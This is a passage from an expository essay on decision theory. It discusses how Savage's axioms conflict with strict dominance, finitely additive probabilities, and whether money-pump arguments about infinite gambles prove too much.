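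This limit has awkward consequences. The philosopher Vann McGee objected that if utility is bounded, we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the happiness would start far enough in the future. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagined a Methuselah who prefers any chance of living longer, however small, to a certain dollar, if the extra life is long enough. This sounds sensible, but someone could then construct a gamble on his lifespan that he would trade any finite lifespan for, which exposes him to losses like Lin's. Russell and Isaacs admit they aren't sure what to think.

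### Savage's axioms and strict dominance

Some sure losses remain even when utility is bounded. Utility is bounded in Savage's version of expected utility theory, which still conflicts with dominance. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. He counted every assignment of an outcome to each state as an act, and every set of states as an event with a probability. If an agent's preferences satisfy his seven postulates, P1 to P7, she maximises expected utility for some probabilities and some bounded utility function.

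In 2026, Shuo Li published a theorem about these postulates in a LessWrong post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, based on proofs written with Jingni Yang. Suppose that there are countably many states, which means that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and that outcomes are amounts in some interval, such as $0 to $1. Then no preferences satisfy both of these conditions:

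- Savage's postulates P1 to P7.
- Strict Dominance: for any acts f and g, if f(s) ≥ g(s) in every state s, and f(s) > g(s) throughout some non-null event, then f ≻ g.

An event is null if changing the outcomes of acts in that event never affects the agent's preferences, so in Savage's theory the null events are those with probability zero. Li and Yang reach the same conclusion for uncountably many states, but only by assuming the axiom of constructibility, which can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of set theory.

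The conflict arises because Savage's probabilities need only be finitely additive. Finite additivity means that if no two events in a finite list can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Most probability theory also assumes countable additivity, which extends this rule to infinite lists of events.

The difference appears when we pick a whole number at random, with all equally likely. Each number must have probability zero, because if each had the same positive probability, enough of them would add up to more than 1. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, explains how to assign the probabilities. We start with an equal chance for each number from 1 to N and let N grow. The even numbers end up with probability 1/2, the multiples of 7 with 1/7, and the powers of 2 with zero. For some sets the proportion doesn't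 converge, but we can still choose consistently among the values it keeps approaching. The result is finitely additive but not countably additive, since every number has probability zero and all of them together have probability 1.

If an agent has countably many states and satisfies Savage's postulates, her probabilities can't be countably additive. The postulates require that she can divide any event of positive probability so that one part has whatever smaller probability we choose. We can't divide a single state, so it must have probability zero. Countable additivity would then give all the states together a probability of zero, but that probability must be one.

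### An act that ties with one it dominates

Let f pay $1/n if the number is n, and let g pay nothing. Suppose utility equals dollars. Since f pays more than a cent only for numbers below 100, and those 99 numbers together have probability zero, the expected utility of f is at most 0.01. The same argument works for any smaller positive amount, so the expected utility of f must be zero, as is that of g. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, although f pays more whatever the number is.

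Stinchcombe notes that examples like this work for any probabilities that assign zero to every finite set of numbers, provided that utility is continuous, so he had already covered much of the countable case. Li and Yang's proof doesn't assume continuity. Strict Dominance itself requires utility to increase with money, and an increasing function has at most countably many jumps, so they can find a base payment just above which utility doesn't jump and add ever smaller bonuses to it.

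*Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker 1993) had already shown that such violations occur when the range of utilities contains an interval and the probabilities are, loosely speaking, "constructive". Wakker describes an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms and is willing to exchange an act for one certain to turn out worse.

Stinchcombe finds the case of f and g less serious than it sounds. For any amount above zero, the agent is certain that f beats g by less than that amount, so nobody can use her indifference between the two to take a fixed sum from her. She is willing to exchange f for g but doesn't prefer to. She still can't break such ties in favour of the dominating act, because the theorem implies that her preferences would then violate one of Savage's postulates.

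### Larger losses from missing probability

Finitely additive probabilities can also lead an agent to lose a fixed sum. Stinchcombe discusses an example that Seidenfeld and the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1983. Someone tosses a fair coin where the agent can't see it. If it lands tails, a machine picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If it lands heads, the machine picks in the same way half the time, and otherwise gives every whole number an equal chance. The agent holds a ticket that pays $60 on tails and nothing on heads, and her utility equals dollars over this range.

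She values the ticket at $30, so she pays $1 to exchange it for a sure $35. Then she hears the number. Whatever it is, tails was twice as likely as heads to produce it, because the equal-chances method gives each number probability zero. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in tails rises to 2/3. She now values the ticket at $40, so she pays another $1 to exchange the $35 for it. In every state, she ends up with her original ticket and $2 less, even though she maximised expected utility in each trade.

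A sophisticated chooser would refuse the first exchange. But suppose she held the $35 and knew that a seller would offer her the ticket after announcing the number. She would foresee accepting the offer and would pay $1 now to prevent it, although she could keep the $35 for free by refusing the offer when it came.

Before the announcement, she gives a 25% chance to the coin landing heads and the machine using the equal-chances method. None of that 25% is included in the probability of any particular number, so it is lost when she hears one. This example doesn't quite fit Savage's theory, because individual states have positive probability, but Stinchcombe notes that one can construct a less convenient version in which none do.

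He also describes a series of bets from Ernest Adams (1962) about an unknown positive whole number. The probability that the number is n is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the probabilities add up to only one half. For each n, someone pays the agent 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars, and she must pay back 90 cents if the number is n. She gains a little from each bet on average. But if she accepts them all, she collects 50 cents and pays out 90, so she loses 40 cents whatever the number is. The converse Dutch book theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only finite sets of bets.

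### Which restriction prevents which loss

None of the usual restrictions prevents all of these losses.

| Restriction | Lin's tickets | The tie between f and g | Paying twice for the $60 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Countable additivity | No effect | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Finitely many outcomes for each option | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |

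Countable additivity doesn't help Lin because the chances in the St. Petersburg game already satisfy it. A defender who wants to cover infinite cases therefore needs both bounded utility and countable additivity, or something similar.

Requiring countable additivity means giving up Savage's aim of evaluating every possible act, since some sets of states will then have no defined probability. One reader of Li's post preferred this solution and cited a version of Savage's theory by Villegas that uses it. Li agreed that the theorem doesn't apply there, but thought an artificial general intelligence should be able to evaluate all acts. The restriction may matter less than it seems to because, as Stinchcombe observes, it never limits an act's payoff in any single state. Changing a permitted act in one state gives another permitted act.

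Stinchcombe's own solution is to add states until the probabilities become countably additive. In the coin example, the missing 25% goes to new states beyond all the ordinary numbers. If the agent learns she is in one of them, she knows the coin landed heads. Her credence in heads after the announcement is then 1/3 with probability 75% and 1 with probability 25%, which averages to the 1/2 she started with. The seller can no longer count on her buying the ticket back.

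*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper on the same conflict, lists other ways to block it, including an explicit dominance axiom and limits on the acts, outcomes or states. It concludes that separating beliefs from tastes, as Savage did, doesn't by itself guarantee dominance, so anyone who relies on dominance has to say which further principle guarantees it.

Gustafsson avoids the issue in *Money-Pump Arguments* by defending expected utility only for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Wakker showed that acts with finitely many outcomes satisfy strict dominance under Savage's axioms. Gustafsson says that we need another axiom to extend the theory to countably many outcomes: the part of Countable Independence that concerns "at least as good as". Lin violates that part too.

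But limiting outcomes doesn't stop the agent from paying twice for the $60 ticket, which has only two possible payouts. There are infinitely many things she might hear, so Hammond's restriction to finite decision trees does exclude her case. Russell and Isaacs would reply that questions with infinitely many possible answers are normal. For example, before you look out of a window, you don't have a finite list of everything you might see.

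### Whether money-pump arguments prove too much

Critics of money-pump arguments instead conclude from infinite cases that a sure loss can't show that preferences are irrational, because even an agent with perfectly reasonable preferences can suffer one.

Gustafsson answers this objection for an infinite series of offers. Suppose someone offers an agent a dollar, then another, and so on without end. She can stop at any time and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay a further dollar. Each offer seems worth accepting, yet accepting them all leaves her a dollar poorer than accepting none. Her only relevant preference is for more money over less, which is hard to call irrational.

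He replies that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. If it did, she would foresee at the first offer that she would accept all the later ones, so she would be choosing between losing a dollar and losing nothing. She should then refuse the first offer, which contradicts the requirement to accept every one. Gustafsson uses a more cautious form of backward induction to argue that rationality can't even permit her to accept them all.

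She still can't avoid missing out on money, because wherever she stops, she would have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should refuse the first offer, since she would have no reason to stop at any particular later one. If she planned to stop after a googolplex of offers, she would want to continue once she got there. He concludes that money-pump arguments would prove too much if missing a sure gain counted as a sign of irrationality. They avoid this because they rely only on the agent paying for something she could have kept for free.

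This answer doesn't cover Lin. When she pays $50 to cancel the meeting, she pays for a ticket she could have kept for free. She has only two choices to consider, and backward induction leads her to pay. So if Gustafsson extends his standard to gambles with infinitely many prizes, he has to call her preferences irrational.

That conclusion would be reasonable if her preferences were strange, but Methuselah's have the same structure and don't seem strange. Someone who thinks Methuselah is rational can't also hold that paying for what one could have kept for free always shows that one's preferences are irrational, and would need another reason to criticise the player who buys a commitment to Risky.
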